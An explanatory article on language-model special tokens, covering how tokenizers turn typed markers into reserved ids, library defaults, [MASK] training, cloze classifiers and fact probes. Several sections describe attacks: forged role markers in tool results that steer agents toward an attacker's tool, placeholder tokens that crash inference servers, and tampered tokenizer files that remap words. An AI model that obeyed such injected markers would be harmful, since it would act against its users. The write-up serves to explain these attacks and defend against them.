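# How special tokens such as [MASK] can steer a language model's predictions

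## What special tokens are and how a model reads them

A special token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that has a control function and does not stand for ordinary text. The best known is [MASK], which marks a gap in a sentence for the model to fill. Others mark the end of a document, the start of a user's turn in a chat, or text returned by a search tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as reserved entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic content.

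A typical chat model has only a handful of special tokens, but they have a disproportionate effect. Someone who can insert one into the input, or choose the words around one, can change what the model predicts. In an agent (a model that can call tools such as email or a web browser), software acts on those predictions, so changing them can also change the actions the agent takes.

### From text to prediction

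A language model computes with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, the token id. Most tokens are subwords, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has 151,646, and *核心概念* ("Core concepts"), by Qwen's developers, counts 151,643 of those as ordinary subwords. The other three are control tokens, which take the next free ids. A thread on the Hugging Face forum, *How to understand the special tokens?*, lists them as 151643 for the end of a document, 151644 for the start of a turn and 151645 for its end.

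OpenAI gives a sample of such a stream in its guide to the message format of gpt-oss, its open-weight models (anyone can download and run them). The reply "2 + 2 = 4." is eight ordinary ids: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The next number, 200002, is the reserved id that signals a finished answer, and only its value sets it apart from the rest of the list. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the model's input as one flat sequence of ids, in which a small reserved subset marks where instructions end and untrusted data begins.

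Each id is a row number in a table that the model learned during training. The model looks up the row and gets the token's input vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add two more learned vectors to it, one for the position in the text and one for which of two sentences the token belongs to:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i] + S[s_i]$$

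Here $t_i$ is the token id at position $i$, and $s_i$ is the sentence. Later models often treat position differently, but they keep the lookup $E[t_i]$. Like any other token, [MASK] has a row in the table $E$. That row is the same in every sentence, so it holds no information about which word is missing, and the model has to get that information from the rest of the text.

A token can affect the prediction at another position only through attention. The tokens' vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, the attention mechanism computes for position $i$ a weight for every position it can access. The weights sum to 1, and the vector at $i$ takes in a weighted average of information from those positions. This is how "film" affects the prediction at [MASK] in "It was a [MASK] film".

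At the end the model turns the final vector at a position into a score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds against any other word by $e$, about 2.7. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one word's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Steering a model's prediction means adjusting these scores by changing either the input or what the model learned.

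### Where each type of model makes its predictions

A masked language model such as BERT is trained to recover words that have been hidden from a text. It makes its predictions at the [MASK] positions. Its attention runs in both directions, so it can use the words after a [MASK] as well as the words before it.

Left-to-right models, also called causal or autoregressive models, predict the next token. Each position has access only to itself and the tokens before it. To generate text, the model predicts one token at the end of the text, the software appends it, and the process repeats. GPT, Llama and Qwen work this way, as do most chat models, and they don't need [MASK]. Special tokens in the input serve as context for the next prediction, and the model can also predict special tokens as output. A chat model's reply ends when the model predicts an end-of-turn token and the surrounding software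 detects that token's id and stops generation.

A diffusion language model writes by starting with a row of [MASK] tokens and filling them in over several steps. At each step, it predicts a token for every position still masked, and the software keeps some of the predictions. Like BERT, it uses context on both sides of a gap, but it produces whole passages.

### The main kinds of special token

The kinds of special token in the table below come from several model families, and most of the chat entries are from Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation. The last row is from *Back to Bytes*, a 2025 paper that presents UTF8Tokenizer, a tokenizer that uses raw bytes as its tokens and assigns new uses to the old control characters of computer text. UTF8Tokenizer leaves some of those characters unassigned so that developers can give them a use later without enlarging the vocabulary.

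| Kind | Function | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | Marks a position where the model must supply a word | BERT | Devlin and colleagues |
| [CLS] | Opens every input; its final vector represents the whole input in classification | BERT | Devlin and colleagues |
| [SEP] | Separates two sentences in one input | BERT | Devlin and colleagues |
| [PAD] | Fills short texts up to a common length | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
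| [UNK] | Replaces text that the vocabulary cannot express | BERT | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Beginning of text | Marks the start of the prompt | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| End of text | Marks the end of a document in training data | Qwen | Qwen |
| Role markers | Enclose the name of the role whose message follows | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| Tool-protocol tokens | Mark a tool call or the output of a tool | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
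| Fill-in sentinels | Mark the text before a gap, the text after it, and the missing middle | Qwen | *How to understand the special tokens?* |
| Unused reserved entries | Have no function yet | UTF8Tokenizer | *Back to Bytes* |

No model has all of these. Qwen has no dedicated padding or beginning-of-text token, and it has no unknown-word token because its tokenizer can break any text down into known pieces. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families mark the system, user and tool roles with entirely different token sequences. Yang and colleagues counted the reserved ids that five models' chat formats actually produce: 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 7 for gpt-oss-20b, 8 for Qwen3.8-27B, 12 for Ministral 3 8B and 13 for Gemma 4 31B.

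The oldest of these tokens predate neural language models. Statistical language models needed an end-of-sentence symbol to assign a probability to stopping, and an unknown-word symbol for anything outside their word list. BERT brought [MASK], [CLS] and [SEP] into common use in 2018. Chat models then needed a way to tell speakers apart. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how Llama 2 put one pair of tags around user messages and another around the system message. Mistral AI at first wrote its instruction tags as plain text. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that each tag took about three tokens, and that any user could type one into a message and break the format. The company replaced the tags with reserved ids starting with its second tokenizer version. A fixed arrangement of such markers around system, user, assistant and tool text is now called a chat template.

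### Why a special token outweighs a typical word

The model receives all of these as token ids, as the forum thread says. The thread attributes their "specialness" to how the tokenizer and the software library treat them, but training also makes them special. The word "film" occurs in reviews, chemistry notes and camera manuals, so its one vector has to work in all of these contexts. [MASK] occurs in BERT's training only where the model has to recover a word, and a role marker occurs, in a well-kept training set, only where a turn begins or ends. After enough examples, the vector of such a token signals that one function, and the later layers have learned to respond to it.

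Mistral AI introduces its control tokens during fine-tuning, as ids that are new to the model, so whatever the model learns about them comes from their use as markers. The company's stated reasons are efficiency, security and fewer problems at token boundaries. By contrast, *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a markup language for models, keeps each marker as one unique token in the expectation that its special meaning will be easier to learn. The paper leaves the choice of tokens to further testing.

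Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They tested three models before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The prompts contained an attacker's instruction and a forged role marker, encoded either as its reserved id or as ordinary subwords that spell the same characters. They compared each model's score for the tool the attacker wanted with its score for the tool the user wanted. In all three pairs, the reserved id shifted the scores toward the attacker's tool more strongly after instruction tuning than before. Three pairs from two model families is a small sample, but the direction fits the explanation.

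Role markers also indicate which instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks the roles for gpt-oss in case instructions conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, and tool. Qwen3 instead wraps tool output in a user turn, as a special kind of user message. A web page fetched by a tool therefore has the lowest rank in gpt-oss but appears under the user's role in Qwen3. Both models have to identify the source of a text from a few tokens, and a forged marker is an attempt to make them misidentify it.

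Zhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that text that looks like a marker, but reaches the model as ordinary subwords instead of the reserved id, can have much of the same effect. The size of this effect depends on the model.

### Who can place a special token

Claims about these attacks are easy to misread without knowing which of three very different kinds of access the attacker had.

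A person with text access can supply only characters. Chat users have this access, and so does a stranger who writes a web page or an email that an agent later reads. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the text of a single tool result but not the system prompt, the user's task or the server settings. Such an attacker can type the spelling of a marker, and the tokenizer determines whether it becomes a reserved id. Open-weight models can't rely on keeping the spelling secret because it is public.

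Server access means control of the tokenizer, the chat template and the ids that go into the model. Normally the operator has this access, and it is the defender's main advantage. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has server access to their own copy, and researchers use it in experiments. Zhan and colleagues, for example, replaced the input vector at a marker's position, which they note an attacker cannot do by sending text. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how the model works than about what a stranger can do through a chat window.

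Training access is control over a model's training data or weights. It ranges from slight, for someone who contributes poisoned examples to a dataset, to complete, for someone who publishes an altered model for others to download.

### Basic security terms

*Prompt injection* places instructions in text that a model should treat only as data, such as a command in a retrieved document to forward the user's files. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. The two usually put different people at risk. An injection tends to come from a third party and harm the user, while a jailbreak usually comes from the user.

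A *trigger* is a short piece of input that pushes a model to a particular prediction regardless of the rest of the text. Attackers can search for triggers in a model that nobody has tampered with. A *backdoor* is a response to a chosen trigger, planted in the model during training. Creating one requires access to the training process, but afterward anyone who can submit text containing the trigger can set it off.

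The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal, so it depends on how that goal is defined. Zhan and colleagues count a single-step test as a success when the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. For complete tasks, they use AgentDojo, a benchmark that checks whether the injected goal was reached after the tools ran. Yang and colleagues count a success when a chosen string appears in the output. This is an easier goal than either of the others, so rates from the two papers should not be ranked against each other.

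In Yang and colleagues' tests, injected instructions with no marker around them succeeded 62.5% of the time, averaged over five models. The effect of a forged marker is only the increase over that baseline.

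## How typed text becomes a special token

The tokenizer keeps a list of registered strings, which contains the spellings of the special tokens and of any other tokens that developers added after building the vocabulary. Before splitting typed text into subwords, the tokenizer scans it for these strings and replaces each match with a single id. It then splits only the text between matches into subwords. Some tokenizers store the strings in a trie, a tree of characters that lets them find every match in one pass. Others join the strings into one search pattern.

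When a user types "It was a [MASK] film" for the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the scan finds [MASK] and leaves "It was a" and "film" as ordinary text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation page lists the remaining stages. A normalizer cleans up the text, which here includes converting it to lower case. A pre-tokenizer splits it into words, and a subword algorithm breaks up each word and looks up the ids. Finally, a post-processor adds tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] at the ends. BERT receives seven ids, three of them reserved for special tokens. The list of ids doesn't show that the user typed [MASK] while the software added [CLS] and [SEP].

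With the usual settings, typing [MASK] into a BERT-type tokenizer therefore creates a gap for the model to fill. The *Tokenizer* page for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, lists the mask token among those the library keeps whole during tokenization unless a developer turns on the option to split them. The spelling has to be exact because, according to Hugging Face, the tokenizer by default looks for special tokens in the original text, before the normalizer changes it. Lowercase [mask] then doesn't match and reaches BERT as ordinary subwords.

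### One marker, two encodings

In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison encoded the same marker as a special token and as ordinary text. The marker opens the assistant's turn in Phi-3-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. On the default settings, the tokenizer returned one number, 32001. With splitting switched on, it skipped the match and returned six: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958. The id 29989 occurs twice because the marker has a vertical bar near each end. The model would receive these same tokens if the pieces of text appeared anywhere else.

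The twelve characters of Qwen3's start-of-turn marker can also reach the model as either one reserved id or six subwords. Zhan and colleagues point out that both versions decode to the same bytes. The request, the served text and the audit log therefore all show the same string, so an operator who reads only the text can't tell which version the model received. Customers of a hosted service that accepts only strings also have no way to choose the version.

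Splitting markers into subwords also makes the input longer. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, each forged block contains four markers, and splitting them added 7 to 33 tokens.

### What the main libraries do by default

Libraries differ in how they handle typed markers. OpenAI's tiktoken stops with an error when it finds one. According to a comment in its source code, reproduced in the package host Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, special tokens "can be used to trick a model". In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, the part of the server that converts text to ids turns typed markers into special tokens by default. A code change by IsaacDynamo (2025), *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint*, lets callers turn this off. In torchtune, a library for fine-tuning models, PyTorch's developers deliberately encode typed markers as regular text.

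| Software | Setting | Default | What a typed marker becomes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | split_special_tokens | False | Reserved id | Hugging Face |
| tiktoken | disallowed_special | "all" | Nothing: the call fails with an error | Gemfury |
| llama.cpp, text-to-id endpoint | parse_special | true | Reserved id | IsaacDynamo |
| vLLM | That of the model's tokenizer | Usually no splitting | Reserved id | Zhan and colleagues |
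| torchtune, tiktoken-based tokenizer | Written into the code | Matching off | Ordinary subwords | PyTorch |

vLLM is a widely used inference server, a program that receives requests, runs a model and returns its output. Its row matters most for agents, because Zhan and colleagues found that it passes on a marker inside a tool result as the reserved id.

tiktoken's error is only a starting point. A caller can permit particular special tokens by name, or empty the disallowed_special list, in which case the library encodes all such strings as ordinary text. GPT-2's end-of-text marker is then seven ids (27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29) and no longer the reserved 50256. However, a second function in Gemfury's copy, which returns the ids as a numerical array, hands the full list of special strings to the matcher whatever the caller permitted. As that code is written, emptying the disallowed_special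 list there removes the error and still produces reserved ids, which is the opposite of what the caller wanted.

Rejecting the text outright has a drawback too. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, a user complains that the company's assistant refuses files from a project for learning about language models. The files contain special tokens because they explain how language models use them. One reply calls the refusal a deliberate guard against prompt injection, and another suggests escaping the markers, as web pages do with HTML tags.

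The add_special_tokens setting in Transformers and the add_special setting in llama.cpp control whether the software itself adds tokens such as [CLS] or a beginning-of-text marker. Turning them off does not change how the software handles a marker that a user has typed.

Transformers has had an option to split special tokens since version 4.32.0, released in August 2023. Ding, Xu and colleagues put the share of open models that switch it on at about zero in *Token Injection*, the slides for a 2025 talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe. They add that inference frameworks won't start when it is on. A Qwen configuration quoted in *How to understand the special tokens?* sets it to false.

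Chat software commonly fills in the chat template first, producing one long string that contains both genuine markers and users' text, and then tokenizes the whole string. Splitting markers into subwords at that point would break up the genuine ones as well. Software can avoid this by encoding the two separately, with reserved ids for the markers it inserts and subwords for any text that comes from outside. For example, torchtune encodes the text with special-token matching off and then attaches the beginning and end ids as numbers.

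Willison expected Transformers' own template function to handle untrusted text correctly, but said he would like confirmation. An observation by Zhan and colleagues in vLLM counts against this. A marker inside a tool result became a special token, but it would have been split into subwords if the usual conversion from template to token ids kept untrusted text separate.

### The flag that declares a token special

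When a developer registers a string with a Hugging Face tokenizer, the tokenizer by default matches the whole string and gives it one id, whether or not the developer flags it as special. The flag has other effects, which its name doesn't describe well.

Hugging Face's tokenizers library defines the flag as whether to skip the token when decoding ids back into readable text. The method a developer uses to declare a token special also changes how matching works. A special token matches only the original text, whereas an ordinary added token matches the normalized text by default, so the registered word "yesterday" can match "Yesterday" after lowercasing.

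The flag's third effect, the one that matters for security, is that the splitting option covers only tokens that the configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option doesn't cover tool-protocol tokens. An operator of one of these models can turn splitting on, see the role markers break into subwords, and still have the markers around tool output go through as single ids. Developers may leave these tokens undeclared because agent software has to find tool calls in the decoded text, and decoding can drop special tokens.

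*How to understand the special tokens?* explains that the low-level tokenizers library and the Python layer of Transformers on top of it define "special" differently and read a token's special status from different files. A developer who checks that status may therefore find a token marked as special in one layer but missing from the other's list.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In a passage that Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, compared the parsing of typed markers to SQL injection. He said parsing special tokens in input text leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst".

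In a SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, for instance as the name to look up. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and executes whatever follows as part of the command. Markers typed into chat text can work the same way, because control symbols and outside data share one channel and the software that joins them doesn't keep track of which is which. Ding and colleagues draw the same parallel.

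The comparison is limited because a database parser follows a fixed grammar and a language model does not. In the parser's grammar, a quotation mark always ends the string unless it is correctly escaped, so a programmer who keeps commands and data apart has solved the problem. A language model has only learned from examples how to respond to the marker.

A reserved id doesn't compel the model to act. In more than a quarter of Zhan and colleagues' harmful-tool cases, GLM-4.5 did not call the attacker's tool, even though the forged markers had their reserved ids. A marker spelled in subwords can also still have an effect. Karpathy's remedy can therefore guarantee that a stranger never sends a reserved id, but it doesn't control how the model responds to the text that arrives in its place.

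### Special tokens that crash the server

The comparison better fits the software around the model, which does follow fixed rules. Many inference servers accept images and video as well as text. A reserved placeholder token marks where each image belongs in the sequence, and the server keeps the image's dimensions in a separate list. If a user types the placeholder's spelling without attaching an image, the tokenizer still produces the reserved id, and the server looks for data that doesn't exist.

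vLLM had this fault. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces it to the code that computes input positions. The code counts the placeholders and reads one set of dimensions for each, without checking first that the list has an entry. The read fails and the request ends in a server error. In some deployments the worker process also exits, and capacity stays reduced until someone restarts it by hand. A single request can trigger the fault. The advisory credits Ding and Xu, and describes a reproduction on vLLM 0.10.0 with a small Qwen vision model.

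The severity of this bug depends on who can reach the server. The advisory's text rates it high, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44222*, the entry for the same bug under its standard identifier, gives it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. That score is based on an attacker who has at least a basic account, whereas the advisory's text describes the attack as unauthenticated. Without the account requirement, the standard formula gives 7.5, which is high. The higher score is the better guide for a server open to the public.

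vLLM's developers fixed the bug in version 0.20.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) dates the advisory to 5 May 2026. The timing is a little odd. Ding and colleagues reported the bug in August 2025, and their conference slides from that year already list it as fixed, yet the advisory counts every release from 0.6.1 through 0.19.1 as affected. Either an earlier repair was incomplete or the advisory's range is too wide. In both cases the safe course for an operator is to run 0.20.0 or later.

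Other engines failed in different ways, according to Ding and colleagues. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, a first request corrupted the record of requests in progress and a second one crashed the GPU worker. Ollama, a program for running models locally, read memory outside the bounds of its data and crashed. The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) also lists SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's server TGI as affected, along with hosted platforms such as Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and NVIDIA NIM. Some engines stopped working entirely, which cuts off every customer on a shared server, while others failed only for the user who sent the request.

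By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed their platforms, while SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI and Ollama had not responded. MLX's developers said the problem was not a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as users denying service to themselves. Meta's answer is reasonable if a crash affects only one user's session, but it wouldn't apply to an engine that many customers share.

Ding and colleagues also built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of unusual inputs, to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations. It found none. However, they tested without following what happened inside the engines' code, and they say the question needs deeper work.

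OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* describes an earlier placeholder bug in vLLM, which affected the code for one multimodal model from version 0.8.0 until the fix in 0.8.5. The server rebuilt lists inefficiently when it replaced each placeholder with a run of repeated tokens, so processing time grew with the square of the input length. A request crafted to exploit this could exhaust the server's resources.

Checking that each placeholder has matching data fixes the 2026 bug but doesn't protect other code that assumes its placeholders are valid. Ding and colleagues recommend sanitizing special tokens in user input before they reach the engine, which would also protect code that nobody has audited yet. Both measures are worth using, since a sanitizer can miss a token that its configuration doesn't list.

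### Altered tokenizer files

In all of these cases, the tokenizer itself is presumed intact. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, by the company's AI red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), describes what can happen when someone tampers with it. The mapping from strings to ids is stored in a plain text file, separate from the model's weights, so anyone with permission to write to that file can change which ids the model receives without altering the model.

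For example, BERT's tokenizer normally converts "deny all unauthorized users" to 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102, where the first and last numbers are the opening and closing special tokens and 9772 is "deny". The id for "allow" is 3499. If someone edits the file that maps strings to ids so that "deny" also maps to 3499, the model receives the ids for "allow all unauthorized users", while the user still sees "deny". The common loading code in Transformers accepts the altered file because it doesn't check that each string has its own id.

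The same edit can also change the output text. The model computes the correct answer and produces the id 9772, but the tokenizer prints "allow", and the next program acts on that word. NVIDIA notes that an attacker can remap any string to any id. That includes the reserved ids, so a tampered file could turn an ordinary word into a role marker.

This attack requires access to the server or to the tokenizer's supply chain (the online repository that holds it, the local folder where the library caches it, or the process that builds the software package), so someone who can only type into a chat window can't carry it out. Tokenizer files are an attractive target for an attacker with that access because they are easy to read and edit, they seldom change when developers retrain a model, and hundreds of derived models may share one.

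NVIDIA's team recommends keeping tokenizers under strict version control and auditing them. The program has to check the tokenizer file's integrity when loading it, because an attacker might leave the approved copy alone and point the program to a different folder. The team also warns that logs of input and output text alone may not explain why a system with an altered tokenizer behaves oddly. An investigator would need the token ids too, which would show whether a typed marker had reached the model as a reserved id or as subwords.

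## How [MASK] makes a model predict, and how context steers the answer

When a masked language model receives the reserved id for [MASK], it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. BERT learned to do this by guessing missing words in text. Wilson Taylor proposed the same exercise for people in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is, and called it the cloze procedure.

### The training objective

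Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. For each passage, a program picks 15% of the token positions at random and alters the text there. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text, training adjusts the model's weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $x_i$ is the token that originally stood at position $i$. A position adds nothing to this loss if the model gave the original token a probability of 1. It adds 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The other 85% of positions serve only as context.

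The program puts [MASK] at only 80% of the chosen positions. It puts a random word at 10% and leaves the original word at the other 10%, where the model still has to predict it. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stays the same. Over the whole text, 12% of the tokens become [MASK] and 1.5% become random words.

BERT's training uses this split because developers usually fine-tune the model afterward on a task such as sorting reviews, where the texts contain no [MASK]. Training it to predict only at [MASK] would do little to produce good vectors at ordinary words. With the split, any word in the input might be a replacement or one that the model has to predict, so the model needs a usable vector at every position.

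The split probably makes almost no difference once the model is fine-tuned. When Devlin and colleagues used [MASK] at every chosen position, the fine-tuned model scored 84.3% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 84.2% with the split. They saw a clear difference only when they left BERT's weights fixed and passed its vectors to a separate program that finds names in text, where using [MASK] alone lowered the score from 94.9 to 94.0. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found the split slightly worse than [MASK] alone on four of five fine-tuned tasks and recommend dropping it, but the differences were under half a point and they did each training run only once.

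In the same experiments, the best share of tokens to hide rose with model size: 15% for a model with 51 million parameters, 20% for one with 124 million, and 40% for one with 354 million. Hiding more tokens makes each prediction harder because less context remains, but it gives the model more predictions to learn from. Wettig and colleagues separated the two effects by copying each passage several times and hiding different tokens in each copy. When the model made predictions at 40% of positions but only 5% of the tokens were hidden at a time, its MNLI score rose from 84.5 to 86.9. The copying makes training take several times longer.

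A model trained with 80% of the tokens hidden was about as uncertain at each gap as if it were choosing among 1,100 equally likely words, yet after fine-tuning it kept more than 95% of the usual performance. Evidently, a model can learn a lot about language even when it almost never fills the gaps correctly.

### From the [MASK] vector to a word

Every [MASK] starts from the same vector, and attention adds information from the surrounding text at each layer. By the last layer, the vector at the gap, $h_i$, reflects which words would fit there. To score a vocabulary entry $v$, the model takes the dot product of $h_i$ with a vector $e_v$ for that entry:

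$$z_v = e_v \cdot h_i$$

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors $e_v$ are fixed once training ends, so someone who controls only the input text can change the prediction only by changing the other tokens, which changes $h_i$.

When a text contains several masks, the model predicts them all in one pass, but separately, because each term in the loss depends on the same altered text and not on the model's predictions for the other masks. Attention lets one masked position draw on another, but the vector there started as [MASK] and doesn't encode a word the model has already chosen for that position.

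Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to each of "New York" and "Hong Kong" in "She flew to [MASK] [MASK]". It gives "New" and "Hong" 50% each at the first gap, and "York" and "Kong" 50% each at the second. Software that draws a word for each gap independently will produce "New Kong" or "Hong York" half the time. Filling one gap and then running the model again largely prevents this, because "Hong" in the text makes "Kong" nearly certain. Diffusion language models build whole passages by repeating that step. Most other uses of [MASK] avoid the problem by asking for a one-token answer.

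### Dimensions that serve only [MASK]

*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model represents [MASK] using part of its vector space that it doesn't use for ordinary words. The researchers studied the 12-layer version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. This version represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. They ran 5 million tokens of text through it twice, once with 15% masked and once intact, and collected the vectors at every layer.

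They then asked how many independent directions these vectors occupy. In a strict sense the answer is nearly always 768, because tiny numerical variations fill every direction. So they used the effective rank, the smallest number of directions that accounts for a share $\tau$ of the variance:

$$\text{rank}_\tau(H) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\right\}$$

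$H$ is the matrix of all the vectors, $d$ is 768, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of $H$, whose square measures how far the vectors spread along one direction. Meng and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.9. In almost every layer, the intact text had a lower effective rank than the masked text, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. So some directions are used only when the input contains [MASK]. Fine-tuning on ordinary text must either train those directions from scratch on a small dataset or leave them unused.

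In Meng and colleagues' explanation, the [MASK] vectors are almost copies of each other at the input, so they occupy few directions. By the output they must occupy many, because they have to produce the right probabilities for an enormous variety of sentences. The researchers prove that if the [MASK] vectors at every layer were only combinations of the vectors at ordinary words, repeated attention would average everything toward a single direction, which contradicts the increase in directions that prediction requires. At some layer, therefore, the [MASK] vectors must contain directions that the ordinary vectors lack.

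The proof covers only attention. It leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer and the residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. This gap matters because adding the input back works against the averaging that the contradiction depends on. Meng and colleagues reply, based on the measurement, that these parts don't prevent the problem in practice. The measurement is stronger evidence than the proof, which gives a plausible explanation for the measured result.

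One remedy, MAE-LM, keeps [MASK] out of the main network, the encoder, during training. The encoder receives only the remaining words and their positions. A second, shallow network with four layers takes the encoder's output, with [MASK] vectors in the gaps, and predicts the missing words. Developers discard this second network before fine-tuning.

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, MAE-LM averaged 86.1, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa that Meng and colleagues trained on the same data. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, it gave exactly the right answer 81.1% of the time, against 78.3% for RoBERTa. Adding the extra network but leaving [MASK] in the encoder gave 85.1 on GLUE, so the extra network doesn't explain the gain. Replacing [MASK] with random real words also gave 85.1, because the false words spoil the context. Scores fell as Meng and colleagues let more of the masks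 back into the encoder, which is their best evidence that [MASK] itself hurts performance.

The harm is about one point on GLUE, and the remedy suits only models that will never be given [MASK] again, because using [MASK] in a prompt requires an encoder that has learned to process it.

### Cloze templates and verbalizers

A [MASK] token in a prompt can turn a masked language model into a classifier. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) sets out the standard form of this method, pattern-exploiting training. It needs a pattern, which rewrites each input as a text with exactly one [MASK] (a cloze template), and a verbalizer, which assigns each label one word from the vocabulary. For example, to classify how two sentences relate, the pattern can turn the first into a question and put [MASK] between it and the second,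 with "Yes" and "No" as the label words.

The software reads the model's scores for the label words at the gap and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If $v(y)$ is the word for label $y$ and $z$ is a score, the probability of the label is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_{v(y)})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{v(y')})}$$

Pattern-exploiting training then fine-tunes the model so that these probabilities match the correct labels. Because the model has already been trained to fill gaps, it doesn't have to learn a new output layer from scratch. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) credits the cloze format with drastically reducing the number of labelled examples the method needs.

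The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model. A site sorts film reviews by adding "It was a [MASK] film" to each one, with "good" for positive and "bad" for negative. For the review "The cast is excellent", the model scores "good" at 3.0 and "bad" at 1.0. The share for "good" is

$$\frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{3.0}+e^{1.0}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1+2.7} \approx 0.88$$

so the split is 88% to 12%. The reviewer then adds "but the script wastes them", and the scores move to 1.5 and 2.5:

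$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{2.5}} = \frac{4.5}{4.5+12.2} \approx 0.27$$

The split is now 27% positive to 73% negative, so the label flips to negative. Neither score changed by more than 1.5, but softmax depends on the difference between them, which fell from +2 to −1. That drop of 3 multiplies the odds of the negative label by $e^3$, or about 20.

The model responded correctly in this example, because the added phrase does make the review less favourable. But it would compute its prediction the same way if the phrase had nothing to do with the film, and an attacker can look for a phrase that pushes the prediction in the same direction for nearly every review. Such a phrase is called a universal trigger.

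The percentages also compare only "good" and "bad", so the classifier would report 88% even if those two words together held 1% of the full probability and the model rated "French" or "silent" as much more likely. A confident label from a verbalizer therefore doesn't mean that the model gave either word a high probability.

The developer's choice of label words also affects accuracy. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, note from earlier work that accuracy can vary significantly even between label words with similar meanings. Some systems avoid this by listing the options in the prompt as A, B and C and using the letters as label words. A letter has no sentiment of its own, so the model must rely on the descriptions in the prompt.

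### Fact probes

Researchers have also used the gap to test a model's knowledge. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, which turns facts into cloze statements and checks how highly a model ranks the right word among a fixed list of candidates. The facts come from four sources: three relations about people's births and deaths, 41 relations from Wikidata, 16 kinds of commonsense relation, and 305 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021) gives an example of the last kind, in which "Who developed the theory of relativity?" becomes "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]". LAMA includes only facts whose answer is a single token (*Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining*, 2020).

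The usual score is precision at 1, the share of statements for which the model ranks the right word first. *CoLAKE* (2020) compared several models on a shared list of about 18,000 candidate words:

| Model | Births and deaths (Google-RE) | Wikidata relations (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, a model from before BERT | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| BERT, smaller version | 11.4% | 32.5% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 5.3% | 24.7% |

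Getting nearly a third of the Wikidata facts right is striking for a model with 110 million parameters that nobody had trained to answer questions. It is odd, however, that RoBERTa scored lower than BERT, since it beats BERT on most tasks after fine-tuning and led by two points on GLUE in Meng and colleagues' comparison. Either RoBERTa had stored fewer facts or the statements suited it less well, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

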